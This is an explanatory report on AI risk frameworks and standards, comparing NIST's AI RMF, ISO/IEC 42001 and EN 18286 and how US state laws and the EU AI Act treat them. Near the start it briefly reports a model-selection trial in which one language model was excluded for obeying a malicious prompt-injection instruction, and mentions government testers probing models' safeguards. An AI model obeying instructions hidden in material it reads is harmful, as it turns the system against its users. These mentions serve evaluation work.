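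The other criticism is that companies will produce documents for the auditors and carry on as before. Annual surveillance audits make this harder, because fabricating a year of meeting minutes, test results and complaint files is tedious, and an interview with one recruiter can expose it. But the company normally knows when the auditors are coming, and a vendor may replace the model behind its product several times between visits. Auditors can check whether the vendor reassessed the risks each time, but they will be looking at a sample months later.

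Buyers get the most from a certificate if they give it a modest role. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (Quintino, Moura and Calegário, 2026) proposes a method that does this for choosing language models that help programmers. The method first excludes any model that fails one of five essential conditions, such as resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). It then scores the remaining models under five headings. The provider's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes under operational maturity, which has a weight of 15% and also covers a service agreement and a published record of security flaws. If those three items count equally, moving from the worst to the best score for certification adds only 0.4 points on the method's ten-point scale.

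The researchers chose the weights themselves and have tried the method on only two models, but the order of its steps is sensible. In the trial, Quintino and colleagues excluded one model despite its respectable score of 7.13, because it had obeyed a malicious instruction. An employer buying hiring software could likewise reject any product that fails the employer's own fairness test, and only then ask which of the remaining vendors have certificates.

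## Why do governments publish AI risk frameworks as non-binding guidance?

Governments can publish guidance faster than they can pass laws. They can write it for every industry at once, without first agreeing on how to measure risks that experts still measure badly. In the US, Congress also told NIST to produce a voluntary framework. But a company can drop voluntary guidance as soon as it becomes expensive, and people harmed as a result have no legal claim under it.

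### What Congress asked for

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. It gave NIST two years to work with other public and private organisations to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". This instruction is now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, which covers commerce and trade. NIST released the framework on 26 January 2023.

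Under the Act, the framework has to:

- provide standards, guidelines and practices for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and reducing its risks
- establish common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness, including safety, privacy, fairness and bias
- provide case studies of organisations putting the framework into practice
- align with international standards, as appropriate
- incorporate voluntary consensus standards and the best practices of industry
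- avoid requiring anyone to use particular technology products or services.

All of these duties fall on NIST. Congress did not require companies to use the AI RMF, so NIST could not have made it compulsory. The instruction to align with international standards also helps explain why the AI RMF and ISO's documents have so much in common.

The mandate fits an older American policy. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Private bodies write these standards by seeking agreement among the interested parties. Circular A-119, the White House budget office's guidance on how agencies should follow the policy, says these bodies should be open, balance different interests and hear appeals. The policy saves the government the cost of writing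 standards and lets a company that sells to both public and private customers build one product to one specification.

The AI RMF is an unusual product of this policy because a government agency, NIST, wrote it. Congress partly addressed this by requiring NIST to build on private standards. It also told NIST to help develop AI standards elsewhere, through processes open to all interested parties.

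### How NIST wrote the framework

NIST began in July 2021 with a request for information, a published list of questions that anyone can answer. It then invited comments on a concept paper in December and on full drafts in March and August 2022. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) also mentions three workshops, discussions at public forums and many small group meetings.

NIST calls the process behind its AI Risk Management Framework "consensus-driven", and it published the comments it received, so readers can see which company asked for which change. But NIST decided which comments to accept, and nobody voted on the text, whereas national standards bodies had to approve ISO/IEC 42001.

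An open request can attract many replies. NIST (2026) reports about 400 submissions to a later one, on the security of AI agents. But large companies have an advantage because they employ people to write replies, while a job applicant with a grievance about ranking software probably doesn't know the request exists.

### The case for guidance

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a few months after Congress gave NIST its mandate. The Act entered into force in August 2024, more than a year and a half after the AI RMF appeared. Guidance was faster than legislation in this case, but NIST was not much faster than ISO. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) dates ISO/IEC 23894, an international committee's guidance on AI risk, to February 2023, only a month after the AI RMF.

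Another argument is that one set of binding rules could not suit every use of AI. Laurie Locascio, NIST's director when it released the framework, said that it was meant for many sectors and technologies and "should be universally applicable", as the government technology news site MeriTalk reported. Companies tend to agree. Craig Schlenoff, who heads NIST's division for AI research, measurement and standards, quotes several that answered a 2025 White House request for ideas. Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment, argued that companies should assess the risks of their own uses because this gives them flexibility. CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, wanted the private sector to take the lead in writing standards.

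Schlenoff chose these quotations to promote NIST's work, so they are evidence of what the companies want, but not much evidence of whether the approach protects anyone. A legislature can also preserve flexibility without making everything voluntary, by setting binding rules for only the riskiest uses and leaving the rest to guidance.

Companies may also be more candid with an agency that cannot punish them. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with leading AI labs. According to NIST, these agreements give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. The labs waive their terms of service so that testers can try to break the models' safeguards, and the two sides share the results confidentially. Labs might be less willing to give this access if they expected a fine for every weakness found. The drawback of confidentiality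 is that customers do not see the results.

The argument that non-binding guidance encourages candour is weaker for the AI RMF, because companies do not have to send NIST anything. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI may write more honestly about the software's faults if no regulator will read the file. But a court could still order the employer to hand over the file in a discrimination case, so its lawyers may advise caution.

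NIST's strongest argument for voluntary guidance is that methods for measuring AI risk are immature, so a legislature that fixed a threshold today might require companies to pass a bad test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's draft evaluation method, TEVV-Athlon, as a four-stage process for building assessments around each organisation's objectives instead of using a single test for everyone.

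Measurement is more mature in some areas than in others, though. In 1978, US agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring that treats a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The CV-screening tool with a selection ratio of 0.70 would fall below that threshold. The rule is crude, but it shows that a government can publish a number before experts agree on a perfect definition of fairness.

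Non-binding guidance can also be useful in diplomacy. In its response to the White House, IBM urged the government to keep using the AI RMF to bring allies' AI policies closer to its own. Foreign governments can borrow from a free, voluntary document without accepting American law.

### The case against

An obvious objection to non-binding guidance is that following it can lose an employer money. Suppose a yearly fairness test would cost the employer $40,000. It would prevent unfair rejections that cost applicants $300,000 in lost wages, but would save the employer only $5,000 in legal claims. The total benefits far exceed the cost, yet the employer would lose $35,000. Guidance can make the test cheaper by explaining how to do it, but it cannot make the employer pay for benefits that go to other people.

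Some legislators do not want to rely on voluntary uptake within government. The *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill proposed by Representative Ted Lieu, would require federal agencies to use the AI RMF. The framework would remain voluntary for private companies.

Defenders of non-binding guidance can reply that customers supply some of the pressure it lacks. If large buyers refuse to deal with suppliers that have no risk management, a vendor of hiring software has a commercial reason to test its product. This works best when a fault would harm the buyer itself. But an employer may be satisfied with software that fills its vacancies, even if the software treats some applicants unfairly.

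Guidance also provides no remedy. An applicant rejected by untested software cannot complain to NIST, which has no procedure for hearing individual cases and no power to award compensation. BEUC (2024), which represents European consumer groups, considers even Europe's legally based standards system ill-equipped to deal with AI's risks to consumers. BEUC also supported a proposed EU law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

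Defenders of non-binding guidance usually argue that remedies belong in other laws, such as those on discrimination, product safety and privacy. This is a good argument where such a law exists and people can use it. But a rejected applicant, for example, may not know that software was involved in the decision, let alone have the test results needed to prove a case.

Critics also worry about industry's influence. The companies that answer NIST's questions and attend its workshops are often the ones whose behaviour the guidance is meant to improve, and they have reason to prefer general outcomes to specific limits. NIST can reasonably answer that it needs their technical knowledge and that anyone can read their comments, although publishing the comments doesn't necessarily reduce the companies' influence. Companies may also have less reason to lobby over voluntary guidance than over a binding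 rule, since they can ignore the parts they dislike.

### When the government changes its mind

On 23 July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 recommendations, and over 25 of them named NIST. One was to revise the AI RMF to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. The White House presented this as part of an effort to protect free speech and keep ideological bias out of AI.

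A binding regulation would be harder to change. To change one, US agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, consider comments and explain their final decision, and a court can reject a change they have not justified. They can usually revise guidance without going through all of this.

Congress nevertheless set some limits in the 2020 Act, which requires NIST to define fairness and bias, among other subjects. The Act's instructions for the framework do not mention diversity, misinformation or climate change. NIST can therefore delete the category on workforce diversity, but it cannot stop dealing with bias altogether unless the law changes. Employers will probably still find something about biased hiring software in the next edition.

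How much else NIST removes depends on how broadly it interprets its instructions. For example, a sentence in the 2023 summary lists the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm but doesn't use the words "climate change", so NIST could keep it under a literal reading.

In March 2026, NIST listed a revised AI RMF under the heading "Looking Ahead", among resources meant to advance the administration's priorities. It was still revising version 1.0 in June and at the end of August, when it last described the work. NIST said in August that it would update the Playbook after the framework, but gave no publication date, although 13 months had passed since the Action Plan.

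There are small signs that NIST's vocabulary is changing. In 2023, NIST said it aimed to promote "trustworthy and responsible" AI, while Schlenoff's 2026 slide on the framework refers to "effective and reliable" AI. One slide is weak evidence of a new policy, especially since NIST used "trustworthy" in the title of the critical infrastructure profile it began in April 2026.

Presidents of both parties have influenced NIST's AI work, and the resulting guidance can outlast the orders behind it. NIST traces some of the AI RMF's principles to an executive order Donald Trump issued in December 2020, during his first term. In October 2023, Joe Biden ordered NIST to write guidelines on generative AI. Trump rescinded that order on the first day of his second term, but the resulting Generative AI Profile stayed on NIST's website.

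Supporters of the revision can reasonably argue that an elected government is entitled to change its own advice and that the original wording also reflected political choices. But an organisation that builds a programme around the AI RMF needs the framework to stay stable for years, and revisions that follow elections make that less likely. Companies can keep using version 1.0, though a customer may eventually ask for the revised version.

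### Australia and Singapore

Australia nearly moved from guidance to binding rules but then decided against it. In September 2024, its government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as testing systems and keeping records. Despite its name, this was a voluntary framework, not an ISO-style requirements standard. Alongside it, the government proposed making similar guardrails mandatory for high-risk uses.

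The Responsible AI Index 2024, a survey for Australia's National AI Centre, helps explain why ministers wanted more than voluntary measures. It found that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% met the survey's standards for doing so. Many of the rest may have seen no need to read the guidance because they thought they were already doing what it recommended.

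The Australian government then shifted its emphasis to economic growth. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until the government had reviewed gaps in existing law. In October, the National AI Centre published shorter guidance with six practices in place of the ten guardrails. In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government did not go ahead with the mandatory guardrails. It relied on existing laws and regulators, and promised an AI Safety Institute to help regulators identify new risks.

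Singapore has been more consistent in keeping its frameworks voluntary. It published its Model AI Governance Framework in 2019, and said it wanted to build public trust in AI while leaving companies room to innovate. In 2023, an official at the agency responsible for the policy told CNBC that Singapore was not looking at regulating AI, because it first wanted to learn how companies were using the technology. Singapore added voluntary frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026.

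Singapore also offers companies a tool for producing evidence, AI Verify, which it launched in 2022. It combines software tests of properties such as fairness and robustness with questions about a company's procedures. The employer could run it on a ranking model and show others the report. But AI Verify does not set ethical standards, so the employer would still have to decide whether the result was good enough.

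Australia and Singapore both use binding law for some narrower problems. Singapore's parliament, for example, banned deepfakes of election candidates in 2024. Both governments assume that general laws will deal with most other harm, but that depends on what those laws contain. Australia has had discrimination laws for decades, while Singapore's parliament did not pass its first general law against workplace discrimination until January 2025. For years, a rejected applicant in Singapore could not have relied on such a law, even if employers had good guidance.

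### Are ISO's rules more legitimate?

International standards may seem preferable to guidance that changes with the government, because one government cannot remove a subject from ISO/IEC 42001 by issuing an order. ISO and the IEC approve a standard by a vote of national bodies. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, with abstentions excluded. If 30 members vote and eight oppose the draft, it fails, even though 22 support it.

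| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it? | NIST, after public comments | Experts from national bodies | Experts in a joint CEN and CENELEC committee |
| Who approved it? | NIST | National bodies, by vote | National bodies, by vote; citation in the Official Journal also needs the European Commission's approval |
| What can outsiders see of the discussion? | The comments that NIST received | Very little | Very little: the committee's agendas and minutes are not public |
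| What does the text cost? | Nothing | Readers normally have to buy it | Readers normally have to buy it, though a court ruling favours disclosure |

ISO has a stronger claim than NIST to represent many countries, but its process has been less open. Neither process gives people affected by AI much say, and the delegates who vote at ISO are unelected.

Taking part is also expensive. Suppose following the development of one standard takes 20 working days a year. A charity with three employees, each working 220 days, would give up 3% of its staff time, not counting travel. A company with 10,000 employees would give up less than a thousandth of one per cent. Each may send one expert to a meeting, but the company can easily send another to the next committee. A country with few AI specialists has a similar problem because it may have nobody to write the drafts, even though its vote counts as much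 as any other country's.

KAN (2025), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, wants people affected by a standard to be able to help write it free of charge. It also supports a guaranteed minimum of participation by affected groups in committees that receive EU money, and stronger voting rights for them. These changes would help a trade union or disability group that cannot afford to attend meetings more than another open invitation would.

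The European Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the EU's 2012 rules on standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal's publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. But SMEunited, an association representing small firms, warned in a sponsored statement on EUbusiness, *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that the proposal could reduce these firms' role in standard-setting to supporting EU legislation.

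KAN also wants the texts to be freely available. ISO is funded mainly by sales, so someone else would have to pay for its work. Taxpayers pay for NIST's free documents, but public funding also comes with political instructions. NIST is trying a compromise for some of its newer work. It writes an early version of a standard, called a "zero draft", publishes it for comment and then plans to submit it to a standards body. More people can contribute at the start, although they may have to buy the finished standard. Schlenoff lists the project under NIST's aim of positioning the US "to dominate" AI standards.

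Secrecy matters more when a standard has legal effects, as harmonised standards do in the EU. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, asked the Commission who employed the experts writing standards for the AI Act and requested the agendas and minutes of one working group. In July, before it had an answer, the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions behave. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that consultants should disclose their clients. The Commission's digital policy department replied in late August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

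Before the complaint, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) defended the system by pointing to a mandatory code of conduct that includes transparency, and said that organisers remind participants of it at the start of each meeting. In its later reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission called standardisation a private activity based on consensus and said it has no power to write the technical content. It added that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, that about a dozen had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and that the committee's parent bodies had to report every six months on who was taking part. These checks help the Commission judge the text, but they don't let outsiders see whose interests influenced it.

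The law on disclosure is only partly settled. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, noted that the court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

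The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also noted the Commission's efforts to involve civil society. But in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she asked the Commission to use its influence to make the process more open.

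Anjinho's suggestions are not binding, so the Commission can decline them. The Ombudsman also has no authority over ISO, and a more open European committee would not let the public follow the next revision of ISO/IEC 42001.

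## When does following a framework or standard count in law?

Some legislatures let a company defend itself by showing that it followed a recognised framework. EU authorities presume that a company meeting certain standards has also met the legal duties those standards cover. A company can promise in a contract to follow a framework, or cite its use of one in court as evidence of reasonable care. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may help in some of these situations, but it does not establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. Colorado has replaced the state law that mentioned the standard.

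### Colorado's defence and its replacement

Legislators tried this approach in cybersecurity before applying it to AI. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies a defence against some data breach claims if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's or the ISO/IEC 27000 family. This gives companies a reason to adopt an existing framework without requiring the state to write its own technical rules.

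Colorado's legislators did something similar for AI with a law that Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024. *The Colorado AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as the first AI law in the US to cover many sectors.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies that used high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. An employer that used AI to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment at least once a year and tell applicants about the system. Firms with fewer than fifty employees could avoid some of these duties if they met certain conditions.

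Legislators wrote that a company's programme "must be reasonable considering" the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the law itself. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 were therefore benchmarks for judging a programme, and neither was compulsory. The company's size, the type of system and the sensitivity of the data also mattered, so a warehouse firm with 300 employees could have justified a simpler programme than a national bank.

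A company that met these duties would have had a rebuttable presumption in its favour. If Colorado's attorney general had sued, the court would have presumed that the employer had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

The law also contained an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to prove. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk management guidance, the company had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to be "otherwise in compliance with" the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, though legislators allowed alternatives. The passage on risk programmes joins the same two documents with "or" rather than "and", so a company that followed only one might have had an adequate programme but a weaker defence.

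Since the AI RMF has no pass mark, a judge would have had to decide whether achieving, say, 40 of its 72 outcomes amounted to compliance. ISO/IEC 42001 would have been easier to apply, since its requirements are fixed and a certificate is some evidence of meeting them. Another difficulty was that Colorado's law referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF, so NIST could have changed the state's legal standard by revising its guidance, without a vote in Colorado.

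The defence was probably never raised in court. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses objected to the law's broad risk management duties and impact assessments. In August 2025, legislators postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). A lawsuit followed, and *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026.

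Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, six months after the old one was due to start. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the old law that summer.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mentions neither NIST nor ISO, and it has no duty to run a risk management programme. It concentrates on what companies must tell people and what those people can ask for. The employer will have to:

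- notify applicants that it uses the ranking system
- explain the system's role within 30 days of rejecting someone, if the ranking materially influenced the decision
- tell rejected applicants, on request, how to correct inaccurate personal data
- offer them human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable
- keep records for at least three years.

The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and must consider the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the ranking. An employer whose recruiters overrule the system once in two thousand cases may find it hard to show that they meet these requirements.

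Colorado's law will require vendors to supply information about intended uses, training data and known limitations. It will also restrict risk transfer, one of NIST's four responses to risk. If an employer's contract makes the vendor pay for any discrimination claim, that clause will be void to the extent that it protects the employer from liability for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. The employer can still buy insurance.

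Most companies will get 60 days to cure a violation before the attorney general sues, until this provision expires in 2030. But following the new law "is not a defense" to breaking another law, so a company that sends the required notices can still lose a discrimination case.

The replacement law gives applicants a right to an explanation and perhaps a second look, which the AI RMF cannot give them. Its weakness is that much of the protection comes after a rejection. The old law required the employer to look for discrimination before anyone complained. The employer now has less reason to do so unless it is worried about discrimination law, its customers or its own standards.

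### Texas and California

Texas kept a defence based on following a framework in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. It bans companies from developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, among other purposes. A difference in results between groups is not enough to prove that intent. The CV-screening tool with a selection ratio of 0.70 would therefore not violate the Act without other evidence that someone meant to discriminate.

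A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. If it relies on an internal review, it must also show that it "substantially complies with" the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk management framework. The other three routes do not require this.

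"Substantially" gives a company more leeway than Colorado's wording did, but the Texas legislature did not say how many of the Profile's suggestions a company can ignore. The Profile is also an odd choice for the employer if its ranking system does not generate text or images. The main AI RMF would suit the employer better and should count as another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 probably counts too, although a company might have to argue that a management system standard is a risk management framework. If it does count, a certificate would help prove substantial compliance, but the company would still need to have discovered the violation through its review.

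The defence will probably matter less than it first appears, because the ban covers only intentional discrimination, and a company that intends to discriminate will rarely have a careful internal review to rely on. The defence may be more useful to a large firm where one team misused a system without senior managers knowing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses standards differently. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it will not affect an employer that buys ranking software. Covered developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe how they approach "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

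The law does not name a standard or require developers to adopt one, and following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 is not a defence. But a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. If a developer writes that it will follow a particular NIST outcome before every release, that promise becomes enforceable. Cautious lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague wording, such as a statement that the developer "considers" relevant standards, which commits it to very little.

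These state laws may not last in their present form. Lowenstein Sandler notes that an executive order from the Trump administration challenges state AI laws, and Colorado's legislature quickly removed a reference to a framework from its law. An employer would be unwise to choose a risk management method only because one state currently rewards it.

### Contracts and reasonable care

A company can bind itself to a framework by contract. If the vendor of the ranking software promises to keep its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and then loses it, the employer may be able to end the contract or claim damages. A promise to "follow the AI RMF" is harder to enforce because the parties can disagree about what it includes. The employer would do better to specify the work, such as a fairness test on its own applicants twice a year, with results due within 30 days.

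Rejected applicants are not parties to that contract and normally cannot enforce it, so they depend on the employer to do so.

Public claims can have legal consequences even without a contract. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has acted against companies that falsely claimed to take part in Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring personal data from Europe. A vendor that advertises "alignment" with the AI RMF but has done nothing to support the claim could face a similar complaint, though a vaguer claim would be harder to prove false.

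Frameworks may also matter in negligence cases, where the question is whether someone took reasonable care. A well-known American example is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey, and neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the appeals court still held the owners of these two responsible, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company therefore can't assume that matching its competitors' practice is enough, for example when they all ignore the AI RMF.

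The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed the idea of reasonable care as a comparison. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the resulting loss. Suppose the employer's software ranks applicants for forklift jobs, and checking the licences of the top candidates would cost $5,000 a year. Without the check, there is a 2% chance each year that an unqualified driver injures a visitor, at a cost of $600,000. The expected loss is $12,000, so the employer should pay for the check. (The formula assumes that the check would prevent the accident.)

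The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 contain no such figures, but they can affect the argument. Courts often accept industry standards as evidence of what is reasonable, though not as conclusive evidence. The injured visitor's lawyer could point out that NIST had published free advice on identifying safety risks and that the employer never read it. The employer could instead produce an impact assessment, a test and a named manager's decision. Such records help the employer only if they show that it took reasonable care. If an assessment identified the danger and the employer did nothing, that would probably be worse for the employer than having no assessment.

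Showing reasonable care helps an employer much less in a discrimination case. Under US federal employment law, an employer can be liable for a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. It might be able to show this with evidence that highly ranked applicants perform better at the job, but not with a certificate.

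California's employment discrimination rules come closer to rewarding the right work. Since October 2025, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, has been relevant to claims and defences over automated hiring systems. The quality, scope, date and results of the testing matter, as does the employer's response to the results. The rules do not treat membership of any scheme as a substitute for testing, so a recent fairness test would help an employer more than a certificate would.

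### How a standard gains legal force in the EU

The EU's AI Act gives some standards a formal legal role. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. The "deployer" is the company that uses the system. In the hiring example, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The Act treats software for filtering and evaluating job applicants as high-risk unless a narrow exception applies.

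Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system that "ensures compliance with this Regulation". It lists thirteen subjects that the system must cover, including:

- a strategy for complying with the Act
- design, testing and validation
- data management
- risk management under Article 9
- monitoring after the system goes on sale
- reporting serious incidents to the authorities
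- the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

A small provider can have a simpler quality system than a large one under Article 17 of the EU AI Act, but the system must still give the protection that the Act requires. This duty falls on the vendor of applicant-ranking software, so an employer does not need an Article 17 quality system merely because it uses the software. The employer has other duties, such as following the vendor's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the ranking. It can become a provider, though, if it selects applicants with a general chatbot that was not sold for recruitment.

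Article 40 contains the presumption of conformity. A standard has to go through several steps before a provider can use it in this way:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard.
2. CEN and CENELEC draft and approve it.
3. The Commission checks the text against the AI Act.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

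According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the last step gives a standard the presumption. The word "harmonised" causes some confusion because ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's "harmonised structure", which refers to its clause headings and is unrelated to EU law.

The presumption changes who has to explain their position. If a provider shows that it meets a cited standard, the authorities need a reason to conclude that it has nevertheless broken the law. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may use another method, but it then has to explain why that method is adequate.

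For some products, standards also affect who assesses compliance. A provider of a high-risk biometric system can do its own assessment if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to do such assessments. Providers of hiring software can do their own assessment whether or not they have applied the standards, so even under a binding law, the vendor of the ranking system may sell it without an outside audit.

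### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 rather than ask the Commission to cite ISO/IEC 42001, because the ISO standard is not fully aligned with the AI Act. Citing the ISO standard would have saved time, as it existed before the Act became law. CEN has since adopted it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026.

One difference between the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 is the meaning of risk. Under the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. An organisation using ISO/IEC 42001 starts from its own AI objectives and chooses its own criteria for an acceptable risk, though it must also assess effects on people. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, explains that the Commission instead expected standards that deal with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and that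 apply to AI systems as products.

ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves more to the organisation than Article 17 does. A provider can leave a high-risk product out of its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, but the Act still applies to that product. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days and sooner after a death. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on working out what the organisation must report and to whom, but sets no deadline of its own.

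EN 18286 treats quality as meeting the AI Act's requirements for each AI system. This brings it closer to the everyday sense of product quality than ISO/IEC 42001, which mainly concerns how well the organisation runs its AI work. Suppose a vendor has sensible policies, trained staff and regular audits, but never examined the data behind its ranking software for bias. It might get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate if the auditors sampled other products. Under EN 18286, skipping that examination would be a quality failure, because the Act requires it for that system.

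The AI Act does not set a minimum selection ratio or a maximum fall for applicants with career breaks, so EN 18286 cannot take one from it, and the vendor still has to decide what is acceptable. But the vendor has to justify that decision against the Act's protection of health, safety and rights, and a regulator can disagree. A vendor that breaks its duties as a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small firm.

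CEN-CENELEC called EN 18286 the first standard in support of the Act when it announced the standard in July 2026. It applies to every sector and belongs to a wider set. A quality management standard can require a procedure for checking training data, for example, but a provider needs other material to know how to check the data well.

Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave EN 18286 its legal standing on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, says the Commission announced the reference on 19 October. Articles written before then often state that no harmonised standard supports the AI Act, which is no longer true.

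It is less clear how much legal benefit a provider gets from following EN 18286. A presumption of conformity can extend only to the duties that a standard covers. In the AI Act as adopted in 2024, Article 40 applies the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, on subjects such as data, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's request for standards likewise referred to Articles 9 to 15. Article 17, which requires a quality management system, is outside both ranges.

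A strict reader could therefore argue that meeting EN 18286 does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 17 itself. The Commission's decision to cite a quality management standard suggests that it does. Until the authorities or a court settle this, a vendor should read the decision together with Annex ZA, which shows how a harmonised standard's clauses correspond to the law. Even if the strict reading is correct, a regulator would need a good reason to reject a quality management system built to a standard that the Commission had reviewed and cited. The vendor would still have to show separately that the ranking software meets Articles 9 to 15.

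### The new deadlines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to give providers more time, partly because the standards were late. The regulation mentions this delay near the start of its reasons. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

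| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A hiring vendor thus has almost 14 months between the citation of EN 18286 and the start of its duties. That should be enough time to adapt an existing ISO/IEC 42001 system, but a vendor that must first work out which of its products are high-risk may need most of that time. The delay is harder on job applicants, who will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection, although discrimination and data protection laws already apply.

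### What a company with only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can claim

If the vendor has an accredited certificate that covers its ranking software but has done no other work on the AI Act, its sales staff may want to claim more than the certificate supports.

| Possible claim | Is it justified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001" | Yes, within the certificate's scope | Outside auditors checked this |
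| "We have done some of the work for Article 17" | Yes, if the vendor can identify which parts | The two overlap on risk, data, testing, records and responsibilities |
| "We meet a European standard, so the law presumes that we comply" | No | EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 is a European standard, but the Commission has not cited it under the Act |
| "Our certificate covers EN 18286 as well" | No | EN 18286 has different requirements |
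| "Our ranking software complies with the AI Act" | No | The auditors did not assess the software against the Act |
| "We have a defence in Colorado" | No | The replacement law contains no such defence |
| "We have a defence in Texas" | Not from the certificate alone | The vendor must also have discovered the violation in one of the ways that the Act lists |
| "We took reasonable care" | Perhaps | The certificate is evidence, which a court can weigh against other evidence |

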